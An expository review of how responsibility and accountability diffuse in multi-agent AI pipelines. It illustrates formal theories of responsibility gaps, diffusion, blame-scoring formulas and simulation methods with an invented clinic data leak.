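# Agent-based simulations of how accountability diffuses in multi-agent AI pipelines

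## Accountability, responsibility gaps and what a simulation would have to predict

A multi-agent AI pipeline is a group of AI agents that divide a task and hand work to one another. An AI agent here is a language model that uses tools, such as a code runner or file editor, to pursue a goal someone has set for it. When a pipeline does harm, several people and programs have usually contributed, and it can be unclear which of them should answer for the result. Researchers have tried to predict when responsibility will be unclear, using formal theory, computer simulations and mock pipelines in which real language models do the work.

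An imaginary online clinic wants its appointments page to load faster. The product manager, who owns the page, gives the task to an orchestrator, an AI agent that splits a task and assigns the parts to other agents. The orchestrator tells a coding agent to store a copy of the page's data so that the server doesn't have to fetch it for every visitor. The coding agent does, but it puts the copy, which includes patients' names, at an address anyone can open. A checking agent has instructions to look for faults, including privacy faults, and can flag a change but not block it. It runs the tests, which all pass, and raises no flag. An engineer approves the deployment, and for a day strangers can read who is seeing which doctor.

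The task passed through a delegation chain, which is a sequence of people and AI agents. This chain is an ordinary one. Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, describes both of its building blocks in its guidance, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). They are a supervising agent that calls on specialists and a sequence in which each agent's output becomes the next one's input. IMDA also recommends human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions.

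The coding agent caused the leak by writing the change that introduced it. The checking agent was supposed to catch it. The engineer could have stopped it by refusing the change, whatever anyone else did. The product manager must answer for it to the clinic's director. Each of these answers can be disputed. For example, the orchestrator is also a cause, since there would have been no stored copy without its instruction. But who caused the leak, who was supposed to catch it, who could have stopped it and who must answer for it are separate questions, and a model built to settle one of them does not settle the other three.

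### Accountability, responsibility and blame

Who must answer is a question of accountability, which Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defined as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The forum is whoever is owed the account, such as a superior, a court or a parliament. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens considers the possibility of consequences essential, even if nobody ever imposes any, because without it the actor is only supplying information. He also holds that transparency is not enough. By that standard, a complete log of what the clinic's agents did does not amount to accountability if nobody has the task of reading it.

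AI agents fit this definition only in part. The checking agent can produce an explanation when the engineer asks for one, but it is hard to say what would count as a consequence for it. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, think software agents could still both give and demand accounts. In their fictional example, a human operator questions rescue robots about a late delivery and learns that one of them relied on a two-hour-old map. The consequence is a change to the rule on how old a map may be, rather than a punishment.

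Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, reserve accountability for humans but show how delegation can still weaken it. Their example is a recruiter who ranks candidates with software that she doesn't know is unsuited to the post. She can give her reasons truthfully and still not give a satisfactory account. The engineer who approved the clinic's change because the tests had passed is in much the same position.

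In a delegation chain, each agent is supposed to answer to whoever gave it the task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, applies this rule to a chain in which A delegates to B and B to C. If C's work fails, A holds B liable, and B seeks recourse from C. In principle, someone is then liable for every harm. In the clinic, though, B is the orchestrator, which has no money or job to lose, so the recourse stops there unless a person or company takes responsibility for it. Tomašev and colleagues also warn of an "accountability vacuum" in long chains, because no user can reasonably audit an agent many steps removed. They suggest fixed points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything downstream or halt and ask a human for new authority.

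"Responsibility" is a looser word than "accountability". Cranefield and Oren separate its forward-looking meaning, an obligation to perform a task, from its backward-looking meaning, a causal link between an agent's behaviour and a failure. The checking agent had forward-looking responsibility for privacy faults, while the coding agent bears backward-looking responsibility for them. Managers make a similar distinction in project charts, where any number of people may be "responsible" for an activity, meaning that they work on it, but exactly one is "accountable".

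Blame requires more than causation. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) sets out the standard view that a person is morally responsible for an outcome if their act or omission was a cause of it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Ignorance does not excuse someone who was negligent. An executive can be responsible without having foreseen the particular mistake, as long as mistakes of that kind were probable. So the engineer is not excused just because she never noticed the public address. It matters whether an engineer in her position should have known that stored copies of patient data are apt to leak.

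### Many hands and responsibility gaps

Thompson's *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) describes the underlying difficulty as the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute in so many ways to a government's decisions that it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them. An official can then offer the familiar excuse, "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have". Thompson objects that if this excuse clears one person, it clears all the others too, and no one is responsible. He therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had no other sufficient act been present.

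Bovens looks at the problem of many hands from the perspective of the forum, an outsider trying to find out who did what. A regulator investigating the clinic could fine the company as a whole, call the director to account for everything done under her, or hold any one member of staff answerable for all of it. It could also apportion blame by actual contribution, which Bovens considers the most morally adequate option. That option depends most on facts that are hard to establish when many people are involved. Thompson adds that even a perfect apportionment may not account for all of the harm, because the harm can exceed the sum of the individual faults. He would then look to whoever designed the organisation or failed to fix it, which at the clinic means whoever decided that the checking agent could flag but not block.

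A responsibility gap is a harm for which no single agent meets the stated condition for being responsible, so whether a gap exists depends on the condition. If the condition is that somebody had the job of looking for privacy faults, the clinic's leak leaves no gap, but it would have left one if the orchestrator had omitted privacy from the checking agent's instructions. Under a counterfactual condition, an agent is responsible if it had an action that would have prevented the harm whatever the others did. The engineer meets that condition. But suppose the orchestrator gives the coding task to two agents and forwards whichever version arrives first, and either of two engineers can approve it. If both versions leak and both engineers approve, none of the four could have guaranteed a different outcome alone, so there is a gap.

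Jiang and Naumov (2025) point out in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* that writers on AI also use "responsibility gap" for a different worry, that a system without moral agency cannot bear responsibility for its decisions. A human approver can make this gap look closed without closing it. Tomašev and colleagues warn against the "moral crumple zone", Elish's term for a person who lacks meaningful control over an outcome and is in the chain only to absorb liability.

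A missing record is a different problem. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) lists "evidence fragmentation" and "responsibility ambiguity" as separate breakdowns in systems of AI agents. Someone might be responsible for the clinic's leak, but nobody can identify them because the logs are split among three suppliers.

### Two meanings of diffusion

"Diffusion of responsibility" has two technical meanings in this literature, and they are easy to run together.

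Formal diffusion occurs when two or more agents each meet the condition for being responsible for a harm. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025) uses "diffusion" in this sense, as does the work of Jiang and Naumov, to describe a decision procedure. Finding it requires a list of what each agent can do and which combinations of actions cause harm. At the clinic, the leak occurs exactly when the coding agent writes it and the engineer approves it. Either could have prevented it regardless of what the other did, so both are responsible under the counterfactual condition. The checking agent is not responsible, although its job was to catch the fault, because nobody has to act on its flag.

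Behavioural diffusion occurs when agents that would prevent a harm when working alone fail to do so in a team. A list of the agents' powers will not reveal it, so researchers have to give the coding agent the whole job and see whether it checks who can open the stored copy, then place the same agent in the pipeline and see whether it still checks.

Jiang and Naumov themselves shift from the formal meaning of diffusion to the behavioural one. After defining diffusion formally, they call it an underlying cause of the "bystander effect", in which people who see something bad happening leave it to others to step in. That may be true of people, but the definition doesn't establish it because it contains no beliefs or motives. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) study behavioural diffusion and explicitly distinguish it from the formal kind. They note that a formal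 result by Naumov and Tao resembles one of their own conclusions but does not predict their findings, because the two teams mean different things by diffusion.

A designer who mistook the formal measure of diffusion for a forecast of negligence would choose the worse of two pipelines. In the first, the clinic's checking agent gains the power to block, so three agents rather than two could each have prevented the leak. Formal diffusion increases, but leaks may well become rarer. In the second, the checking agent and the engineer are both removed, so only the coding agent can prevent a leak within the remaining pipeline. This eliminates formal diffusion, but it also leaves the coding agent's work unchecked. The formal measure can also miss negligence. A coding agent that alone has the power to prevent a leak may still check less carefully once it has information that another agent is checking,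 and a formal analysis would show no diffusion.

Policy documents also use the term more loosely. IMDA warns that multiple actors in an agent's lifecycle can end up "diffusing accountability", by which it means the spread of duties across developers, vendors and deploying companies. This is closer to the problem of many hands than to either technical meaning.

### Simulated agents and AI agents

An agent-based model is a computer program that simulates individual agents to study what they produce together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023) traces the method to work on segregation and cooperation in the 1970s and 1980s, and notes that the agents may represent humans, institutions or microorganisms. The modeller specifies rules for how each agent behaves and a network of who interacts with whom, runs the program many times,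 and measures some outcome for the group.

The simulated agents in such a model need not contain any AI, and a checking agent can be a single line of code. Suppose the coding agent writes a leak with probability *p*, the checking agent flags a leak with probability *q*, and the engineer reads a flag, and so refuses the change, with probability *r*. If she refuses only flagged changes, a leak reaches the public with probability *p*(1 − *qr*). With illustrative values of 2% for *p*, 70% for *q* and 50% for *r*, 13 leaks reach the public in every 1,000 changes.

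The calculation so far needs only arithmetic. Simulation becomes worthwhile when the numbers depend on one another, for instance when the engineer reads a smaller share of the flags as more of them pile up. To count the harms for which nobody is responsible, the program also needs a rule for when someone is responsible, which it applies to each leak after the run.

In a rule-based simulation like this one, behavioural diffusion occurs only if the modeller builds it in, for example by lowering *q* whenever a human approver comes later in the pipeline. Running the model can then show the effects of this slackening, but not whether real AI agents slacken.

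A pipeline experiment can test that, because real language models fill the roles. In one task from Srinivasan and colleagues, a project-manager agent and eight coding agents build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The team's instructions are to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000, but the two goals cannot both be met on the patient records supplied. The researchers choose the underlying model, each agent's role and tools, who can contact whom, and the opening tasks, but they do not script what any agent does. They typically run each arrangement about 30 times, measure the share of sepsis cases the finished program catches, and compare the team with a single agent given the same job.

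*SocioVerse2* (2026) shows that agents driven by a language model can directly replace rule-based ones. It implements classic agent-based models, including Schelling's model of residential segregation, once with the original rules and once with a chain of prompts to a language model, keeping the agents' observations and available actions the same. But the two kinds of agent differ in how much a reader can inspect. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) explains that a conventional model's mechanisms are explicit equations or rules that a reader can examine and vary, whereas an agent driven by a language model makes decisions using opaque model weights and a prompt.

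Some simulations combine language models with fixed rules. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) treats the choice of how much behaviour to leave to each as a central design question. It also relays a criticism that language models tend to converge on an "average persona". In the clinic, this matters more for simulating the engineer than the coding agent. A language model standing in for the coding agent is the same kind of system, or nearly so, but it may poorly imitate a person with forty approvals to get through before lunch.

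### What a useful prediction would contain

The clinic would want a prediction before it switched the pipeline on. The modeller would start from the delegation structure: who hands work to whom, what each agent's instructions cover, who can flag a change and who can block one, and how many changes reach the engineer in a day. From this, the model would have to predict at which step faults get through without an owner, and how often. To use an invented figure, it might predict that four of every 100 changes containing a privacy fault will pass the checking agent and go live without an owner. "Without an owner" needs a fixed meaning, because a model might predict well under one definition and badly under another. It could mean that no agent meets a stated condition for being responsible, or that an agent which would have stopped the fault when working alone let it through in the team.

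The step matters because the remedies differ. An engineer who approves too much needs fewer approval requests or more time to review them, while a checking agent that lets faults pass may need wider instructions or the power to block. The clinic can use the rate to judge whether the remedy is worth adopting.

Many claims about these systems fall short of this standard. The claim that longer chains blur accountability is plausible, but it doesn't specify a step or a frequency, and almost any incident would seem to support it. Solozobov includes the effect of delegation depth among his four propositions, but calls it an analytical expectation for later empirical work to confirm or refute. If a modeller named the checking step and predicted four in 100 before seeing the clinic's records, a few months of deployment could show that the prediction was wrong.

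## Theory of decision procedures that leave nobody, or several agents, responsible

Much of the formal work defines "without an owner" in terms of counterfactual responsibility. This concept goes back to the principle that a person is morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the principle its usual wording in a 1969 paper that argued against it. Jiang and Naumov, like several others in AI, read "could have done otherwise" strictly, to mean that the agent had a guaranteed way to prevent the harm.

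They study procedures in which each agent acts once, in a fixed order, and knows what the earlier agents did. Write *v*₁ to *v*ₙ for the agents' actions and γ for the statement that the result is acceptable. Agent *i* is responsible when

¬γ ∧ ∃*v*ᵢ ∀*v*ᵢ₊₁ … ∀*v*ₙ γ

In words, the result was unacceptable, and given the earlier actions, agent *i* could have done something that would have made the result acceptable whatever actions followed.

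### Four small examples

One of Jiang and Naumov's examples is a real accident in which Naumov's uncle braked at a yellow light and the lorry behind hit his car, breaking his neck. In their model, the lorry is too heavy to stop in time, so there is a collision whenever the uncle brakes. The lorry driver could not have prevented the collision, but the uncle could have by driving on. The uncle alone is therefore responsible, even though he was trying to obey the law.

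In their pollution example, two factories share a river, and the fish die only if both pollute. If both do, responsibility is diffused in the formal sense, because both factories are responsible: each could have saved the fish by not polluting.

Ann, Bob and Charles enter a salsa competition as a team. They must present a man and a woman in the same colour, and each dancer owns a red, a white and a blue costume. They forget to coordinate, turn up in three different colours, and are disqualified. Nobody could have guaranteed a match without knowing what the others would wear, so nobody is responsible, which is called a responsibility gap. If they instead dress one after another and Ann goes first, Bob can match her, and so can Charles after him. Both men are then responsible for any failure, so diffusion replaces the gap. If Ann goes last, she alone is responsible, because she can always match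 one of the men, while neither man can guarantee a match.

Changing the order of decisions doesn't always help. In many US states, a prisoner on death row gets clemency only if a board and the governor both support it. Suppose the board refuses, the state executes the prisoner, and DNA evidence later proves the prisoner innocent. The governor had no power to overrule the board, and the board could not have guaranteed clemency because the governor might have refused it. Nobody is therefore responsible, and the same is true if the governor goes first and refuses.

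Making agents decide in sequence also cannot remove diffusion that exists when they all act at once. Either factory can still save the fish by refraining, whichever decides first.

### Three stopping rules for the clinic

All of this applies to the clinic's pipeline. After the coding agent has written the leak, only the checking agent and the engineer still have to act. If the checking agent raises no flag and the leak goes live, responsibility depends on who had the power to stop it.

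Suppose the engineer may refuse a change only if the checking agent has flagged it. If the agent fails to flag a harmful change, nobody is responsible, as in the clemency case. The engineer could do nothing without a flag, and the agent could not have guaranteed a safe result, because the engineer might have ignored its flag. If the agent had flagged the change and the engineer had approved it anyway, she would be responsible. If either of them can stop a deployment alone, both are responsible, as in the two factories case. Under the clinic's actual rule, the engineer alone decides, whether or not the agent flags a change, so she alone is responsible.

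| Who can stop a deployment | Responsible for an unflagged leak, leaving out the coding agent | Responsible if the coding agent counts too |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer, but only after a flag | Nobody | Coding agent |
| The checking agent or the engineer, each alone | Checking agent and engineer | All three |
| The engineer alone | Engineer | Coding agent and engineer |

The right-hand column has no gap, because the coding agent could always have kept the patients' names out of the stored copy. Mathematics can't settle whether the agent should count as a responsible party. *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (Shi, 2023) compares autonomous agents to young children, who affect what happens but are not proper subjects of responsibility, so their guardians have to be considered. If the clinic takes that view and counts only people, the rule that requires a flag does leave a gap, which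 an auditor relying on the fuller model would miss.

### Why avoiding diffusion requires a single decider

In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Pavel Naumov and Jia Tao asked what a procedure must look like to avoid diffusion, so that no outcome, good or bad, ever has two responsible agents. Their agents act in turn and know all the earlier moves. An agent is a "dictator" at some point if, from there on, it can bring about any of the possible decisions whatever the others do. With two agents, a procedure without diffusion must have a dictator from the start. With more agents, it must be an "elected dictatorship", in which every possible sequence of moves reaches a point where some agent is a dictator.

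Their example is an invented colonial constitution. The Assembly passes a bill and sends it either to the King, who makes the final decision, or to the Governor. The Governor returns the bill to the Assembly for a final vote if he is happy with it, and sends it to the King if he has concerns. Nobody is a dictator at the start, but whoever ends up with the final decision has become a dictator by that stage.

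A rough version of the argument starts with the last agent who has a real choice, such as an engineer who can approve or reject. If an earlier agent could have steered the process to a point where approval was impossible but didn't, and the engineer then approves, two agents could have prevented the approval, so responsibility is diffused. In a procedure without diffusion, therefore, no earlier agent can have had the power to rule out an outcome, and the last agent must have every outcome open to it. The full proof also handles agents who move more than once, by shrinking the procedure to the smallest one that leaves everyone's powers unchanged. With two agents, the process amounts to a race to become dictator. One agent always has a winning strategy in such a race, and could therefore force any decision from the start.

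A procedure can have a dictator and still leave more than one agent responsible, so the converse is false. In the paper's model of the US Constitution, Congress is a dictator because it can reject a bill or override a veto. But when the President vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override the veto, both are responsible for the bill's failure.

At the clinic, avoiding diffusion between the checking agent and the engineer would mean letting one of them decide alone and losing the second check. That would not be worthwhile if diffusion in this sense did no harm by itself. Experiments are needed to test whether naming one AI agent as safety lead makes a team more careful.

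Naumov and Tao (2025) prove a matching theorem about gaps in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*. When everyone knows the earlier moves, a procedure for making a yes-or-no decision is free of gaps exactly when it is an elected dictatorship. In one of their examples, a dean can either settle a question or hand it to a committee of three, which votes by paper ballot. No committee member can guarantee the result, but the dean could have settled it either way and so remains responsible for whatever the committee decides. The clinic's product manager is in the same position if they could have shipped or cancelled the change themselves instead of handing it to the orchestrator.

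The theorem requires a responsible agent for every outcome, including the harmless ones, so it does not show that only dictatorial procedures avoid gaps in responsibility for harm. Naumov and Tao discuss the rule for launching US nuclear missiles, which requires an order from the President and two officers turning their keys at the same time. After a launch, all three are responsible, since each could have prevented it. If the country is under attack and no launch follows, no one person could have guaranteed a launch, so nobody is responsible and the rule has a gap by their standard.

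Jiang and Naumov consider only violations of a stated constraint. If the constraint is that no missile may fly, the same rule has neither a gap nor a dictator. Their pollution example is similar because neither factory can kill the fish by itself. The clinic wants someone to be responsible for each leak and doesn't much care who gets credit for a safe release. By that standard, letting either the checking agent or the engineer stop a deployment creates neither a gap nor a dictator. The equivalence also fails when there are more than two possible decisions. Naumov and Tao give a procedure with a "maybe" in which one agent can prevent any particular outcome but no agent can force an outcome.

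### Voids and fragmentation

Braham and van Hees (2018), in *Voids or Fragmentation*, also derive a result about dictators, but they use a less demanding test of responsibility. An agent must have causally contributed to the outcome and must have had an alternative that would have made it less likely to contribute. It need not have been able to guarantee any outcome.

Their "void" is an outcome for which nobody passes this test. For example, two friends agree to meet but forget to say where, and there are two equally likely places. They go to different ones. Neither could have made a choice with a better chance of success, so neither is responsible for the missed meeting.

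Fragmentation means that the people responsible for an outcome are responsible for different features of it. For example, an economics department is choosing between Ben and Alice, who both work on social choice theory, and Charlie, an econometrician. The vote is a three-way tie, which the chair breaks in Ben's favour. The member who voted for Alice is responsible for the department hiring a social choice theorist, but not for it hiring a man. The reverse is true of the member who voted for Charlie. The theorem is that a procedure with at least three possible outcomes that never produces a void or fragmentation must have a dictator.

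Braham and van Hees would accept fragmentation to rule out voids, because a void would let culpable managers escape responsibility after a disaster such as the Bhopal gas leak. Fragmentation is probably normal in AI pipelines anyway. At the clinic, the coding agent helped make the names public, and anyone who should have been watching the live page helped keep them public for a day. Neither is responsible for everything that happened. Formal diffusion is different because it makes several agents responsible for the same thing.

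The weaker test also changes the verdict on the rule that lets the engineer refuse only flagged changes. The checking agent's silence was enough to let the leak through, and flagging the change would have made the leak less likely. Under this test the checking agent is responsible and there is no void, if an AI agent can be responsible at all.

### Where the definition gives odd verdicts

Counterfactual responsibility is all or nothing. Suppose the engineer may refuse only flagged changes and acts on 99% of flags. The checking agent could have removed nearly all the risk by raising a flag, but it isn't counterfactually responsible for staying silent, because a flag wasn't guaranteed to prevent the harm. Hiller, Israel and Heitzig (2021), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Formalized Responsibility Ascription*, argue that raising the probability of a harm is a ground for responsibility, as well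 as causing it. They hope that designers will use such measures to test systems for responsibility voids in advance.

In one of their examples, two parts of a distributed system can each run a costly test for a failed component. The second can't tell whether the first has run the test, and if both skip it, the failure goes unnoticed. Hiller and colleagues attach no probabilities to what the agents will do, partly so that an agent can't excuse skipping the test by saying it assumed the other had run it. Once responsibility comes in degrees, somebody also has to decide how to divide it. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) does this with a formula from game theory.

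The basic definition also takes no account of what an agent knew. In Naumov and Tao's example, Alice holds a long straw and a short one, and Bob draws one. He could have drawn the other, so he is counterfactually responsible for the result, which is absurd if he couldn't tell them apart. Naumov and Tao therefore define "epistemic" responsibility, which roughly requires that the agent also knew how to prevent the outcome. If the clinic's engineer must release one of two versions of an urgent fix and can't tell which one leaks, she is in Bob's position. Under the epistemic definition, gap-free procedures no longer match elected dictatorships exactly, and Naumov and Tao can only place them between two variants of elected dictatorship.

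Adding a knowledge requirement excuses fewer people than one might expect. In the original story, the engineer didn't know that the change leaked, but she did know that refusing it would prevent any leak it might contain. She is therefore still responsible, and would be even if she had reviewed the change carefully. Neither definition requires refusing to have been a reasonable option. Braham and van Hees think an alternative should count only if it is reasonable, but they leave this condition out to keep the model simple. The condition matters a great deal for an engineer with forty approvals to get through, because she can't refuse them all.

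A newer theorem includes foresight among its conditions. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, require that nobody bear responsibility without contributing causally, or bear more of it than they could foresee. They also require that somebody always bear a non-trivial share, and that the shares account for the whole outcome. They prove that, in their model, these conditions cannot all hold once the AI agents' autonomy passes a certain threshold and a feedback loop contains both people and AI agents. Computational runs on 3,000 synthetic groups agreed with the theorem, which helps check the mathematics but can't show that real pipelines fit the model. The clinic's pipeline, as described, has no such feedback loop, though it would gain one if the engineer's comments went back to the coding agent.

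In another tradition, an agent is responsible for what it made certain, rather than for what it could have prevented. Logicians call this "seeing to it that" something happens, or STIT. If the clemency board and the governor refuse simultaneously, each refusal is enough to ensure the execution, so both are responsible for it. Shi adapts the idea to agents who act in turn. An agent sees to an outcome if it could guarantee that outcome from the start, never lost that ability, and was the one who removed the last chance of any other outcome. A board that goes first and refuses meets this definition, as does the checking agent when its silence leaves the engineer with no power to refuse.

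Shi proves that the two kinds of responsibility together never leave a gap when there are two agents, but they can when there are three. The three-agent example comes from a real case. In 2014 Barry Beach, who was serving a 100-year sentence in Montana for murder, petitioned for clemency. The board intended to refuse and the governor was in favour, so legislators introduced a bill to let the governor decide alone. Had the legislature rejected the bill and the board then refused clemency, nobody would have been responsible in either sense for keeping Beach in prison. The board would not have seen to it, because at the start the legislature could still have taken the decision away from it. In fact, the state's House of Representatives approved the bill, and the governor granted clemency in November 2015.

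Shi adds that the legislature would have been responsible for the gap itself, since it could have prevented the gap by passing the bill. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, develop this idea with an example from academic conferences. If a reviewer fails to review an assigned paper, the reviewer is responsible. If nobody assigned the paper, there is a gap, and the programme chair is "second-order" responsible for it. If the chair is ill and has no replacement, there is a second-order gap. They prove that when *n* agents act in turn and an acceptable result is possible, somebody is always responsible at order *n* or lower.

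At the clinic, if the engineer can refuse only flagged changes, the checking agent is second-order responsible for the gap, because raising a flag would have made the engineer responsible for any leak. This formally assigns responsibility for the gap, but to a program that has nothing to lose. If the director chose this rule when she could have let the engineer refuse any change, she is second-order responsible too. This fits Thompson's advice to look to whoever designed the organisation.

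### Checking a large pipeline

A person can check every combination of actions by hand for two or three agents, but ten agents with two options each have 1,024 combinations, and thirty have more than a billion. Shi's method for finding gaps takes time proportional to the size of the fully written-out procedure, which doubles with each additional two-option agent. Jiang and Naumov asked whether one can work instead from a short formula that describes which combinations are acceptable.

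There appears to be no fast general way to check a procedure for gaps or diffusion. To confirm that a procedure has no gap, one must show that *for every* harmful combination of actions *there is* an agent with an alternative that works *for every* later response. Computer scientists call this pattern Π₃ ("Pi-3"). Checking for diffusion has the shorter pattern for-every, there-is, which is Π₂. Jiang and Naumov prove that the two problems are "complete" for these classes, meaning that they are as hard as any question of the same pattern. Oddly, checking that every harm has exactly one responsible agent is only Π₂-complete, a lower class than checking for gaps alone. Allowing higher orders of responsibility, up to order *d*, lengthens the pattern to Π₂*d*₊₁. A fast general method for any of these problems would also prove that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is quick to solve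 (P = NP), which few researchers expect.

These are worst-case results. A pipeline of forty agents, any of which can veto a deployment, is as easy to analyse as one with two such agents. Analysis gets hard when the agents' powers interact, for instance when a flag counts only if two of three checkers agree and the orchestrator hasn't already sent the change down another route. Jiang and Naumov conclude that designers can't count on finding a good procedure by verifying candidates one by one.

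A program can sample the pipeline's behavior by running it thousands of times with randomly drawn actions and looking for a responsible agent after each leak. This estimates how often no agent is responsible, which the logic alone can't do. But sampling can miss rare gaps. If one leak in 10,000 has no responsible agent, a sample of 1,000 leaks will contain no such case about nine times out of ten.

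A simulation can also record an agent as responsible when nobody was. To decide whether the checking agent had a guaranteed remedy, the program has to account for every response the later agents could have made. If it only samples those responses, it may miss the one that defeats the remedy. The frequencies also depend on how often the simulated agents raise flags, ignore them and approve changes, and researchers have to measure or assume those rates.

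## Formulas that divide blame among agents

A simulation of the clinic's pipeline would log what each agent did to each change, but it needs a scoring rule to assign responsibility from that log. Counterfactual responsibility only classifies each agent as responsible or not. Other rules give each agent a number, and their results differ often enough that two modellers with identical logs could report different gaps. All of these rules score responsibility or blame. They can't measure accountability in Bovens's sense, which also requires someone to answer to.

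### Degree of responsibility and degree of blame

If Mr B wins an election by six votes to five, each of his voters made the difference. If he wins 11–0, none of them did, since he would have won without any one of them. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, wanted a measure that still counts those eleven voters as causes, but as lesser ones. They define an agent's degree of responsibility for an outcome as

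1 / (*k* + 1)

where *k* is the smallest number of other choices that would have to change before the outcome depended on this agent. In the 6–5 election *k* is 0, so each of the six has degree 1. In the 11–0 election five others would have to switch sides before one vote became decisive, so each voter has degree 1/6. An agent that was not a cause has degree 0.

If either of two engineers can approve a change alone, and both approve one that leaks, neither is counterfactually responsible. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives each a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because if one had refused, the other's approval would have been decisive.

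Chockler and Halpern also take the other agents' actual choices as given, which the counterfactual test doesn't. This removes the gap for the salsa dancers who wore three different colours. Given what the others wore, any one dancer could have produced a match by changing costume, so all three have degree 1.

The measure can also reveal redundancy. If three safeguards all work and any one of them would be enough to keep the patients' names private, each has degree 1/3 for that result, and the clinic could lose any two without a leak. If all three fail, each has degree 1 for the leak.

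Degree of responsibility does not depend on what the agents knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore define an agent's degree of blame as its expected degree of responsibility over the situations it thought possible before it acted. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. Only one rifle holds live bullets, and nobody knows which. The marksman who fired it has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0. If each thought he had a one-in-ten chance of holding it, each has degree of blame 1/10.

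If the clinic's engineer thought the change had a 2% chance of leaking when she approved it, her degree of blame is 0.02, although her degree of responsibility is 1. If a competent engineer would have put the chance at 30%, her blame is 0.3 by that standard. Chockler and Halpern leave the choice of standard open. In their example, a doctor gives a patient with high blood pressure a drug that kills him. The doctor has no blame relative to his own beliefs, because he didn't know about the side effect, but he has a good deal relative to what he would have known had he read the literature and taken the patient's blood pressure. A simulation that reports blame therefore needs to record what each simulated agent expected, and perhaps what it ought to have expected, both of which the modeller has to invent unless someone has measured them.

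### One event, several verdicts

The same formula can give different results depending on how much detail the modeller includes. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits first. Each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2 if the model records only who threw, but if it also records whose rock hit, Billy's degree falls to 0 and Suzy's can rise to 1. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (Baier, Funke and Majumdar, 2021) uses game trees instead, and *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) describes a game-based measure that gives both throwers 1/2. If two engineers approve a change that causes a leak within a minute of each other, and the first approval deploys it, whether the second engineer bears any responsibility depends on whether the log has timestamps and which formula the modeller chose.

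Hiller and colleagues describe a case in which two formulas for responsibility give opposite results. Two self-driving cars approach each other and will crash unless both move to their own right or both to their own left. Neither knows what the other will do, and they crash. The score for risk taking measures how far an action fell short of the best response in the worst situation the agent couldn't rule out. Both cars score 1, which makes them fully responsible. The score for negligence subtracts the risk that no available action could avoid. Left and right were equally risky, so both cars score 0, which leaves a responsibility gap.

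Hiller and colleagues also prove that no such score can meet three seemingly modest conditions at once. An agent should get the same score for the same action in situations it can't tell apart. It should get 0 if its action was the only one certain to avert the harm, and 1 if its action was the only one certain to cause it. Suppose the first car has already turned, and steering left is now either the second car's only safe choice or its only fatal one, but the second car can't tell which. The first condition requires the same score for steering left in both cases, while the other two require 0 in one case and 1 in the other. The designer therefore has to decide whether agents should be blamed for bad luck.

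### Blame as lost performance

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, score how agents behave on average instead of scoring one event. They start from the return *J*, the total reward a team can expect from its members' policies, with later rewards counting for less. A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions. If π\* is the best possible set of policies and πᵇ is the set the team follows, the team's inefficiency is

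Δ = *J*(π\*) − *J*(πᵇ)

For any group *S* within the team, Δ(*S*) is the improvement if the members of *S* switched to their best policies while the other agents kept their current ones.

The simplest formula is marginal contribution, which blames each agent for the improvement it could have made alone. Max-efficient rationality distributes as much blame as possible without charging any group *S* more than Δ(*S*). The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff. To compute it, let the agents correct their policies one after another, record the improvement at each agent's turn, and average over every possible order. For agent *i* in a team of *n*, this gives

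*β*ᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [Δ(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − Δ(*S*)]

where the sum runs over all groups *S* that don't include *i*. The Banzhaf index uses the same differences but gives each group equal weight, 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. Triantafyllou and colleagues add a formula of their own, average participation. It splits each group's Δ(*S*) equally among the members whose correction would help at least one group, then averages over all the groups.

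| Property | Marginal contribution | Max-efficient rationality | Shapley | Banzhaf | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never assigns more than the total loss | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Assigns exactly the total loss | No | No | Yes | No | Weaker version |
| Never charges a group more than it could have saved | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Treats equal agents equally | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
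| Spares agents whose correction never helps | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Depends only on the agent's own contributions, and rises with them | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Never blames an agent more for performing better | Yes | No | No | No | Weaker version |

Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no formula can always meet all four of these conditions: the blame adds up to the total loss, equivalent agents get equal blame, agents who make no difference get none, and no agent gets more blame for performing better.

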